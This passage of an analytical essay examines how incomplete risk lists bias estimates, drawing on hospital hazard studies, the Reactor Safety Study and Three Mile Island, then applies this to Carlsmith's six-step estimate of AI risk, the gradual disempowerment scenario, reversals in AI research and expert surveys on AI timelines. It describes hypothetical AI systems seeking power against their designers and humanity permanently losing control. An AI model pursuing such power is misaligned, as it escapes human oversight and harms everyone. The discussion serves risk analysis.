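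Hospital studies have compared actual lists of possible failures with recorded incidents. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* reports that review teams had listed the type of incident in 13 of 22 recorded cases involving two antibiotics (59%). Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, a type of error that is not unusual. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) compared a list of 36 possible failures in lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre with 38 incidents from two years. The list covered 25 of the incidents (66%), and nine of the other 13 were delays or problems with appointment times.

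These studies suggest that reviews miss roughly 35% to 45% of what goes wrong, but the studies count a late appointment the same as a serious overdose. None of the 38 radiotherapy incidents was worse than a minor radiation incident. A team that concentrates on serious harm may leave out many small problems and still cover most of the danger, or it may miss the one rare failure that matters most, and incident counts don't show which has happened.

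Another check is to have two teams review the same system. For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran two workshops on the same day at a service for patients taking blood thinners. The groups had the same facilitators, the same diagram of the work and a matching mix of staff, but used different methods. One group listed 61 risks and the other 72, and each list included fewer than half of the other's risks.

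The overlap between two lists can also be used to estimate how many hazards both teams missed. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by tagging a first catch, releasing it, and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in a second. If the teams find N₁ and N₂ hazards, and N₁₂ are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂.

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, applied this formula to two contractors competing for a British military project. Midway through the assessment, one contractor had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, with 22 in common. That makes 56 different hazards out of an estimated 67.5, so about 11 were missing from both lists. By the end, the lists had 40 and 41 hazards with 35 in common, or 46 different hazards out of an estimated 47.

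The second result is less reassuring than it looks, because the formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 50 obvious hazards and 50 obscure ones, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each obvious hazard and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. Each team will list about 50 hazards, and about 41 will be on both lists. The formula then estimates a total of 61. The teams have found 59 between them, so they would think two were missing when the true number is 41. A hazard that neither team could have conceived of has no effect on the estimate.

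Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. They think only an approach that covers the whole system, including its people, can be complete. Such an approach would probably find more of the human and management failures that Suokas and Pyy's methods missed, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that the resulting list was complete.

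### Three Mile Island and the Reactor Safety Study

The most debated test of a list of failure paths comes from nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen, which used fault trees to estimate the chance of a serious reactor accident. The commission then asked seven experts with a wide range of views on nuclear safety to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, thought the method was sound but were certain the study had understated its margins of error. The study had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others.

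The reviewers wrote that a mathematically complete fault tree is "conceptually impossible", but they thought it important to be able to show that the omissions are small. In the three years since the study came out, nobody had found a missing accident sequence that would double or triple the total risk. Some reviewers concluded that unidentified sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up", and one of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could be so confident about a system as complex as a reactor.

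Six months later, on 28 March 1979, coolant pumps failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the backup pumps did not work either. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, though the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve. The operators misunderstood what was happening and turned off the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted.

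Whether the study had covered this accident depends on how precisely one describes the accident. The study had warned that small coolant leaks were a larger source of risk than the big pipe breaks that regulators were concentrating on. *TMI-2 Reports Summary*, from the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, notes that the study had also discussed the failure of such a valve to close, and concludes that similar accidents "should have been expected". Wellock, the regulator's historian, writes that the accident "destroyed a reactor, but it saved a report". But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged in a 2016 history that the study had not identified the exact sequence, and in particular had none in which operators misread a meter and switched off pumps they needed. The reactor the study analysed was also from a different manufacturer.

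The broad category was enough to show where research and training should go, and the regulator can fairly be blamed for not acting on it. But listing small leaks as a category is not enough to estimate the probability that they cause a meltdown. The estimate will be too low if it leaves out a common way for that to happen.

According to the staff of the President's Commission, the study's best estimates implied a 13% chance of an accident by the time of Three Mile Island, and its upper bounds implied 80% after 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). An event with a 13% chance is not very surprising, so these figures do not settle whether the study understated the risk. An industry report, summarised in the journal article *WASH-1400* (1981), concluded that the study's margins of error were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly understated".

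*Board Notification* (Purple, 1982) reports a later estimate of the risk of severe core damage, which was much higher than earlier studies had found. Contractors screened about 19,400 reports of events at American reactors between 1969 and 1979 and selected 169 that could have been steps towards such damage. For each one, they calculated the chance that the remaining safety systems would also have failed. The total came to between 1.7 and 4.5 cases per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of at least one case in 400 reactor-years is between 49% and 83%.

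This approach can pick up a path that nobody had listed, provided part of it has already happened somewhere. But the total includes Three Mile Island itself, so it isn't an independent check on whether that accident was likely. The earlier estimates could also have been low because analysts underestimated the probability of listed paths, rather than because they left any out.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, writing about AI, cited the study for having correctly predicted several details of the accident. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a blog post that followed up their claim, concluded that the case has little relevance to whether we can know what to do about AI. Reactor engineers had failure records for valves and pumps and several hundred reactor-years of experience, while nobody has comparable records for an AI catastrophe.

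### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made one of the best-known numerical estimates of AI risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he completed in 2021. He broke one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic position (0.65).
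2. People have strong incentives to build them (0.80).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still seem attractive to use (0.40).
4. Some systems in use do seek power in such ways, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (0.65).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (0.40).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (0.95).

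Carlsmith's estimate is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. It covers only one kind of failure, AI systems that seek power against their designers' wishes. Treating the 5% as the total risk from AI means assigning every other kind of failure a probability of zero.

Suppose a second path, independent of the first, also has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance of avoiding both is 0.949 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90, so the total risk is about 10%, roughly twice the estimate that leaves out the second path.

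An omission can also make an estimate too high. If Carlsmith had overlooked a safeguard that would stop the catastrophe half the time, the original 5% should be 2.6%. Correcting both omissions gives a total of 7.4% if the safeguard works only against the first path, and 4.9%, close to the original figure, if it works equally well against both. We can't tell whether an estimate is too high or too low just from knowing that it is incomplete.

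Reviewers do overlook safeguards. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) proposes measuring a review's quality by how completely it lists safeguards, and finds that Indonesian oil and gas facilities listed them more completely when they repeated their reviews. But anyone adding a safeguard to Carlsmith's chain should first check that it isn't already there. His fifth step, for example, allows for people noticing and correcting early failures, so adding "people will react to warning signs" would count that protection twice.

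A safeguard may also be least reliable when people need it most. In 1975 a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems, because their electrical cables ran too close together. If a safeguard against AI fails half the time overall but 90% of the time in the situations that lead to catastrophe, it lowers the 5.1% only to 4.6%.

### Gradual disempowerment

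Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described a path outside Carlsmith's chain in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and people will have less power to make them. These changes can reinforce each other. For example, companies that rely on AI could use their profits to lobby for favourable laws, and weaker public influence over the law would make those companies harder to restrain.

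In this scenario, no AI system has to seize power or disobey anyone. Each company or government could adopt AI for ordinary competitive reasons and get what it asked for. The scenario therefore doesn't require Carlsmith's third and fourth steps, and solving unintended power-seeking would not prevent it.

It may still be less likely than it sounds. People could keep their votes and their ownership of companies after they stop working, and AI systems that really served their users might warn them and help them organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these rights would weaken once institutions no longer depended on people. How much they would weaken is uncertain, since no modern state has been able to do without most of its population's labour.

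If gradual disempowerment has a 5% chance, purely as an illustration, then treating it as independent of Carlsmith's path gives a total of 9.9%. But the two paths are not independent, because both need capable AI that people want to build. Allowing for these two shared steps lowers the total only slightly, to 9.6%, but it matters a good deal when new evidence comes in. Someone who became certain of both steps would raise Carlsmith's path to 9.9%. If they left gradual disempowerment at 5%, as if it were independent, they would get a total of 14%. Raising it as well gives 19%.

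### Setting the catch-all

Adding one missing path to a risk model still leaves out the others. The simplest way to estimate a catch-all category for them is to ask experts, but the mechanics' estimate for "all other" was about half what it should have been. Doubling the estimate would have been about right for the mechanics but too little for the students, whose estimate needed to be roughly tripled. The right factor depends on how much the list leaves out, so there is no reason to expect the same one to hold for AI.

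A track record is better where one exists. If past lists in a field covered 60% of the risk, we could divide the listed risk by 0.6. This would raise Carlsmith's 5.1% to 8.6%, leaving 3.4% for the catch-all. The incident studies found coverage close to 60%, but they counted mostly minor incidents in familiar systems. A list of ways a new technology could cause an unprecedented disaster may well be much less complete. It may also include paths that are impossible, which a count of missed incidents would not show.

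Where accidents have happened, analysts can start from the total rate and subtract what the listed paths explain. This works for car breakdowns and to some extent for reactors. It is little use for an event that has never occurred, because a clean record rules out only fairly high rates. If there had been no meltdown in 400 reactor-years, the 95% upper limit on the annual risk would have been about 3/400, or 0.75%, well above even the contractors' high estimate. Near misses provide more data, and researchers could study failures of AI systems as the contractors studied reactor events. But they would have to guess how likely each remaining safeguard was to fail, and they would miss any path whose early stages look like normal operation, which might include gradual disempowerment.

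We can also treat the list as a framework that might fail and apply the earlier mixture formula. If there is a 30% chance that the list misses something major, and the risk in that case is 15%, the overall risk is 0.7 × 5.1% + 0.3 × 15%, or about 8%. A critic can see and replace these guesses, but the 15% is no easier to justify than a catch-all would be.

All these methods encourage people to add risk, possibly too much. Slovic and colleagues point out that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence, because people judge probability partly by how easily they can imagine an event. They give the example of genetic engineering in the 1970s, when scientists who had raised a remote risk of contamination soon regretted it, as speculation grew and the most frightening scenarios received the most publicity. A long list of vivid AI disasters could have the same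 effect, especially if nobody puts as much effort into listing ways to prevent them.

Once somebody describes a new failure path, it should move out of the catch-all and get its own estimate. But the catch-all shouldn't necessarily shrink by the same amount, because the earlier list was missing a serious path, which is some evidence that the new list is missing others.

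## Reversals of accepted views within AI research

Estimates of AI risk such as Carlsmith's depend partly on beliefs about how AI systems learn and how well people can understand them. AI researchers have changed such beliefs several times since the 1960s and are arguing over one of them now.

### Perceptrons

A neural network consists of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. A training rule changes the weights when the network gives a wrong answer. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed a network called the perceptron. One version had 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate units and eight output units. Each intermediate unit received signals from at most 40 sensors, and training changed only the weights on the connections to the output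 units.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that such machines cannot do some simple tasks. One of these is parity, which means deciding whether the number of active sensors is odd. With two sensors, the output should fire when exactly one is on. Suppose they connect directly to an output unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ:

1. The unit must stay off when neither sensor is on, so θ is at least 0.
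2. It must fire when only one sensor is on, so w₁ and w₂ are both greater than θ.
3. Then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, so the unit fires when both sensors are on, which is wrong.

For a larger grid, Minsky and Papert proved that at least one intermediate unit must receive signals from every sensor. They also proved that if each intermediate unit sees only a small patch, the machine cannot tell whether a figure is in one piece. Some figures in two pieces would be joined by a small change at either end, but would stay in two pieces if both changes were made. Each change alone has to push the output's total over the threshold. Both together push it higher still, so the machine wrongly reports a single piece.

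These theorems are still correct, but they do not apply to networks with more layers. Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) shows how one extra "hidden" unit solves the two-sensor problem. The hidden unit fires only when both sensors are on, and then sends the output unit a signal of −2, which cancels the 1 + 1 arriving directly from the sensors. A network could repeat this for pairs of sensors, then for pairs of results, and so on, finding the parity of 400 sensors in nine rounds with no unit receiving more than three signals.

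Researchers knew before 1969 that hidden units could help, but they did not know how to train them. In their 1969 book, Minsky and Papert offered only an intuitive judgement that extending perceptrons to many layers would prove "sterile". According to Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), however, people interpreted the book as showing that further progress with neural networks was impossible.

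The field was already in trouble by then. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried repeatedly to train networks with several layers and gave up in about 1965. "I couldn't imagine anything to do it, any way to do it", Widrow told Olazaran. Around the same time, a group at the Stanford Research Institute ran short of money and ideas for its own network. It hired one of Minsky's former students and turned to symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. The book came too late to cause these departures, but Minsky's earlier criticism may have contributed, since he had been a consultant to the institute.

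Olazaran attributes the rejection of neural networks more to the growing authority of symbolic AI than to the proofs. The proofs did not settle what larger networks could learn. But several capable groups had tried and failed to train larger networks. Their failures were reasonable evidence that the problem was hard, though weak evidence that it had no solution.

The solution was an unconceived alternative in Stanford's sense. When a unit has a sharp threshold, a slight change to one of its weights usually has no effect on the output, so the training rule has no basis for adjusting that weight up or down. If a smooth curve replaces the threshold, one can use calculus to find how each weight affects the error, working backwards from the output. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made this method, called backpropagation, widely known in 1986, though Paul Werbos had set out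 the main idea in a 1974 thesis. In 1988 Minsky and Papert replied that little of significance had changed since 1969, and that networks trained this way would not scale up to large problems.

Many researchers in computer vision doubted that neural networks would work well until the ImageNet competition of 2012. Entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A program made five guesses about each new photograph, and it counted as an error if all five were wrong. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used visual features designed by people, and had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered neural networks with eight trained layers and about 60 million weights. Their error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They had used extra photographs to train part of the winning entry, but got 16.4% without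 them. By 2014 nearly all the entrants used neural networks, and the 2015 winner's error rate was 3.6%.

The judgement about training hidden units therefore took 17 years to overturn, and it took 43 years for a result of this kind to convince most of the remaining sceptics in computer vision. The sceptics of 1988 were partly right about the networks of their time, because nobody yet had the fast graphics chips or the huge collection of labelled photographs that the 2012 entry relied on. Some of the early work also lasted. Widrow and Marcian Hoff had devised a rule for training single-layer networks, and engineers used it in modems and to remove echoes from telephone lines.

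### Overfitting

Statistics textbooks of the time implied that a network with 60 million weights, trained on 1.2 million photographs, should have done badly on new ones. A model overfits when it learns the random variation in its training examples instead of the underlying pattern. For example, a curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten noisy measurements but swing wildly between them. Textbooks taught that as a model gains parameters (adjustable numbers, such as weights), its error on new examples first falls and then rises. Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat applied this idea to neural networks in an influential 1992 paper.

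The textbook view had good support. Statisticians had often seen small models overfit. They also had theorems that put an upper limit on how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. This limit rises with the number of different patterns the model can fit, so the theorems give no useful guarantee for a model that can fit almost anything.

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017). They took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and replaced each label with a random one, so a network could learn the labels only by memorising them. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still learned every label. It classified about 10% of new photographs correctly, no better than guessing. When they trained the same network on the true labels, it again fitted them all but classified about 86%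 of new photographs correctly, even without the usual measures against overfitting. The network could evidently memorise anything, so its capacity alone could not explain why it did well on new photographs after training on the true labels.

In *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (2019), Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that error on new examples often peaks at about the point where a model first becomes able to fit all its training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows. They called this "double descent". In one experiment with 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the error peaked at about 10,000 features.

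Ordinary linear regression shows why this can happen. Suppose there are n noisy measurements and p parameters, the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the noise has variance 1. If several sets of parameters fit the data perfectly, we choose the one whose squares have the smallest sum. The average squared error that noise adds to a new prediction is then p/(n − p − 1) when p is less than n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) when p is greater than n + 1. With 100 measurements this gives:

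| Parameters | Squared error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With about 100 parameters, only one solution fits the data, and it must distort the true pattern to match the noise. With 1,000, many solutions fit, and the one with the smallest parameter values overall spreads the effect of the noise thinly across all the parameters. But that solution also underestimates the true pattern, which adds to its error, so whether a very large model beats the best small one depends on the problem.

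Most of the older theory survived. The theorems about capacity are still true, although they explain little about large networks, and the familiar rise in error still appears when models are too small to fit all their data. Scientists rejected the rule of thumb that a model with more parameters than data points will perform poorly. That took about 25 years, counting from the 1992 paper, but the rule had critics almost from the start. The statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995 why neural networks with so many parameters did not overfit, and in 1998 Peter Bartlett proved that the size of a network's weights can matter more than their number. Engineers had also stopped following the rule well before theorists explained why ignoring it worked.

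### Two scaling laws

Once large networks worked, developers needed to know how large to make them. A language model learns by predicting the next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Training takes roughly C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed amount of computing, a developer who doubles the size of a model must halve its training text.

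In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. From experiments with models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, they concluded that the best model size grows as the computing budget to the power 0.73. A developer with ten times the computing should therefore train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Major developers built their models accordingly. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and a model by Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, yet all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

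In March 2022, 26 months after Kaplan's paper, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow about equally, each as C to the power 0.5. With ten times the computing, each should be about 3.2 times as large. The gap between this rule and Kaplan's widens as computing grows. With a thousand times the computing, Kaplan's rule makes the model about 155 times as large, while Hoffmann's makes it about 32 times as large.

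They then tested their rule by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as much text, using about the same amount of computing. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with Gopher's 60%. This was stronger evidence than another fitted curve because the prediction could have failed.

Hoffmann's team suspected that Kaplan's had gone wrong by not adjusting the training schedule to the length of each run. Two papers in 2024 found other causes. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song noted that Kaplan's team, unlike Hoffmann's, had not counted the parameters in a model's embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. The table makes up about 31% of the smallest GPT-2 model but only 0.4% of GPT-3, so between the two, the total number of parameters grows about 1,410-fold while the number outside the table grows about 2,050-fold.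 Leaving the table out therefore makes the best model size seem to rise faster with computing power, mainly among small models like those Kaplan's team studied. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's results for small models without counting the table, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's.

Tomer Porian and colleagues instead reproduced Kaplan's result by training models and then removed its discrepancy with Hoffmann's step by step. They counted the computing in the model's last layer, shortened the period at the start of training when the learning rate is still rising, and tuned the training settings separately for each model size. After these changes, their result closely matched Hoffmann's rule. They also found that the learning-rate schedule at the end of training, which Hoffmann's team had blamed for the discrepancy, was not essential to the match.

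In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from Hoffmann's paper and found that one of its three methods gave a poor fit, with margins of error so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments. After correction, that method agreed better with the other two, so the paper's central finding held up. Hoffmann's team and the earlier one were both right that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as computing grows. But changing the exponent from 0.73 to about 0.5 reversed the practical advice to developers, even though the change looks like a refinement.

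Developers no longer follow Hoffmann's rule closely either. It implies about 20 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. A company that expects heavy use wants a model that is cheap to run as well as to train, so it may train a smaller model on more data. Many recent models are also "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time, so its "size" could mean either number. None of this contradicts Hoffmann's finding, which was only about minimising the cost of training.

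### Whether single neurons mix unrelated concepts

Language models contain blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), whose hidden units are called neurons. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks produce their answers, began by asking what makes each neuron fire. Some neurons clearly responded to one subject, but others seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they responded to unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

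Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explained this by supposing that networks represent more features than they have neurons. Each feature gets a combination of neurons, or a "direction", instead of a neuron of its own. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours and two neurons:

- red is (1, 0)
- green is (−1/2, √3/2)
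- blue is (−1/2, −√3/2)

To check for a colour, we multiply each neuron's activation by the matching number in that colour's direction and add the results. If only red is present, red scores 1 and the other two colours score −1/2, which the network can treat as zero. If red and green are both present, each scores only 1/2. This interference does little harm if features are rare. For example, if red and green each appear independently 1% of the time, they appear together in one in 10,000 cases. But neither neuron now represents a single colour.

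Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that behaved like this. They also pointed to polysemantic neurons in real networks, which were more common in the later layers of an image model called InceptionV1, where features are probably rarer. They thought superposition would probably carry over to real networks, but were much less sure that its geometry would. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found more evidence in a small language model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, they concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". The median neuron scored 0 on their 14-point scale of how well a rater could explain it. Many researchers then turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activity as a longer list of features. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a theoretical text from July 2026, still explains polysemantic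 neurons by superposition.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. Cammarata had helped find the original evidence, a circuit in InceptionV1 in which information about cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. If the network were storing the car information there, later neurons should recover it from the combination. Cammarata reports that none do, and knows of no second published example. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. At least 99% of the neurons in the new model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original's.

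Researchers agree that some features must share neurons if there are more features than neurons, but they disagree about which ones share. On the superposition account, unrelated features can share a neuron because they are seldom active at the same time. Cammarata thinks that related features share, so a small network has one neuron for cars and a larger one has several for different kinds of car. The history of some neurons explains why they appear to mix unrelated features. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

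Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on which weak activations are included and what is considered a single thing. A critic could count the "diy" neuron as mixed, and a supporter could nearly always find some link between two subjects. To test the estimate properly, researchers would need to set the rules in advance and have people who did not know the hypothesis judge randomly chosen neurons.

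*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) avoids part of this problem by looking at what a neuron does to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Judged by its inputs, it looks like an arbitrary mixture, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

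This is good evidence that earlier studies overstated the mixing by looking only at inputs. It does not directly confirm the 90% figure, which concerns a neuron's jobs rather than its output in a single case. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

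The dispute is also about how many neurons a model needs at any moment. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoders do. At Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's experts, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire. The comparison passages were random text, so a rough description might often be enough to tell them apart. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

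*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply published soon afterwards, measured 23 models and allowed each the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. When the reply included a block of neurons that Goodfire had left alone, the share in Goodfire's own model was 12%, higher than the original 7.8%. The larger number of neurons makes a large model's working harder to follow in full, but it does not show that the neurons mix unrelated concepts, since each of the 286,000 could have one clear function.

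Superposition may be real elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find it in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Many layers share that channel, so there is more reason to compress information there. If this is right, researchers will keep the 2022 mathematics and drop its application to neurons, much as physicists kept Fresnel's formulas without the ether. Recent evidence makes it fairly likely that researchers gave up on neurons too early, but most of it is only weeks old, and much of it comes from people who already favour that conclusion.

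### Views that have lasted

Many accepted views in AI have also survived. Researchers have long tested models on examples kept out of training, and the random-label experiment shows why they should. Backpropagation has been the standard way to train neural networks since the late 1980s. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a network misclassify it, and nobody has found a complete fix. The group at the Stanford Research Institute that gave up neural networks also produced one of the most durable results in symbolic AI. In 1968 Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published A*, a route-finding method that programmers still use. It always finds a shortest route if it never overestimates the distance still to go.

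The ideas that have held up are mostly theorems, measured effects or methods that people use every day. The views that were overturned went beyond the evidence, for instance by extending results from small networks to large ones. Medicine shows a similar pattern, since many of its reversed practices relied on an inferred benefit that nobody had measured. But we can easily see such a pattern in a handful of cases when we already know how they ended.

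Like the philosophers' lists of abandoned theories, these hand-picked cases cannot give a reversal rate, because nobody has listed all the views that AI researchers accepted. The cases also range from a verdict on a whole approach to the value of one exponent, and nobody surveyed researchers to find out how many held each view. Researchers could get a better estimate by tracking the general claims in an AI textbook from, say, 1995, as Neuman's team tracked heart guidelines. Some surveys and forecasts record beliefs from a known date, but they mostly concern what AI will be able to do and when, rather than how it works.

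## Recorded expert beliefs about AI and computing, checked against results

Hindsight cannot change a belief that someone wrote down before the outcome. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language models. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Respondents said whether they agreed with 32 statements and guessed how many of their colleagues would agree. The published results cover 327 people who had recently written at least two papers for the field's main conferences, about 5% of all researchers who had done so.

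| Statement, shortened | Agreed in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up established methods could solve practically any important language problem this century | 17% | Unsettled, partly because people disagree about which methods were established |
| Some important problems will need explicit representations of linguistic structure | 50% | Unsettled, but the leading models manage without them |
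| Recent large models are significant steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 57% | Borne out, on most definitions of AGI |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | Still depends on the meaning of "understand" |
| Funding and jobs in the field will fall to half their peak within ten years | 30% | No sign of it so far |
| One of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | Due in 2030 |

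None of these statements came close to the 95% agreement that Vickers requires, so none would count as an overturned consensus even if it proved false. The statement about scaling is also hard to settle. Developers have trained much larger models since 2022, but they have also used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length. Both sides can claim the result, because reinforcement learning is decades old but this use of it was new.

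### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

In 2022, only 17% of respondents agreed with the statement about scaling, but on average they guessed that 47% would, nearly three times the actual share and the largest such error in the survey. They underestimated support for the views that linguistic structure and expert-designed assumptions are necessary by 12 to 19 percentage points.

Part of this error may come from the form of the question. People chose one of five bands, such as 40–60%, and anyone with no idea would tend to pick the middle one. The guesses about scaling varied widely, so the average of 47% partly reflects uncertainty rather than a belief that the field was evenly split. Picking the middle band would also make people look well informed wherever opinion really was evenly split. For example, the average guess was 49% and the true figure 51% on whether a text-only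 model could understand language.

Respondents' confidence did not predict their accuracy. Those who were "completely confident" in their guesses were off by 20.9 points on average, more than any other group, while those who were "slightly confident" were off by 18.5. The sample was also not very representative. Americans made up 58% of it but 35% of the members of the field's main association, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter.

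In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 respondents, mostly academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). This resembles the 2022 result, but the two surveys asked different populations about different goals. The AGI prediction has not been settled and may never be settled clearly, because a doubter can credit any later success to whatever was new in the system that achieved it.

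### Dates for human-level machine intelligence

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers several times when "high-level machine intelligence" will be possible. It defines this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

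AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which 2,778 researchers answered, used nearly the same questions as the previous survey, so the wording can't explain the 13-year change. The most likely cause is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys.

Researchers have also moved their forecasts later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in 2019 another team resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and their 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076. Researchers whom the team contacted for the first time gave 2060. So the apparent stability from 2016 to 2022 may hide quite large changes of mind that cancelled out.

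The answers also depend heavily on how the survey frames the question. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The results also depend on the analysis. Respondents give a few pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts must use judgement to fit a curve to each person's answers and to combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). *Forecasting AI Progress* gives the 2016 result as 2058, while the later paper gives 2061.

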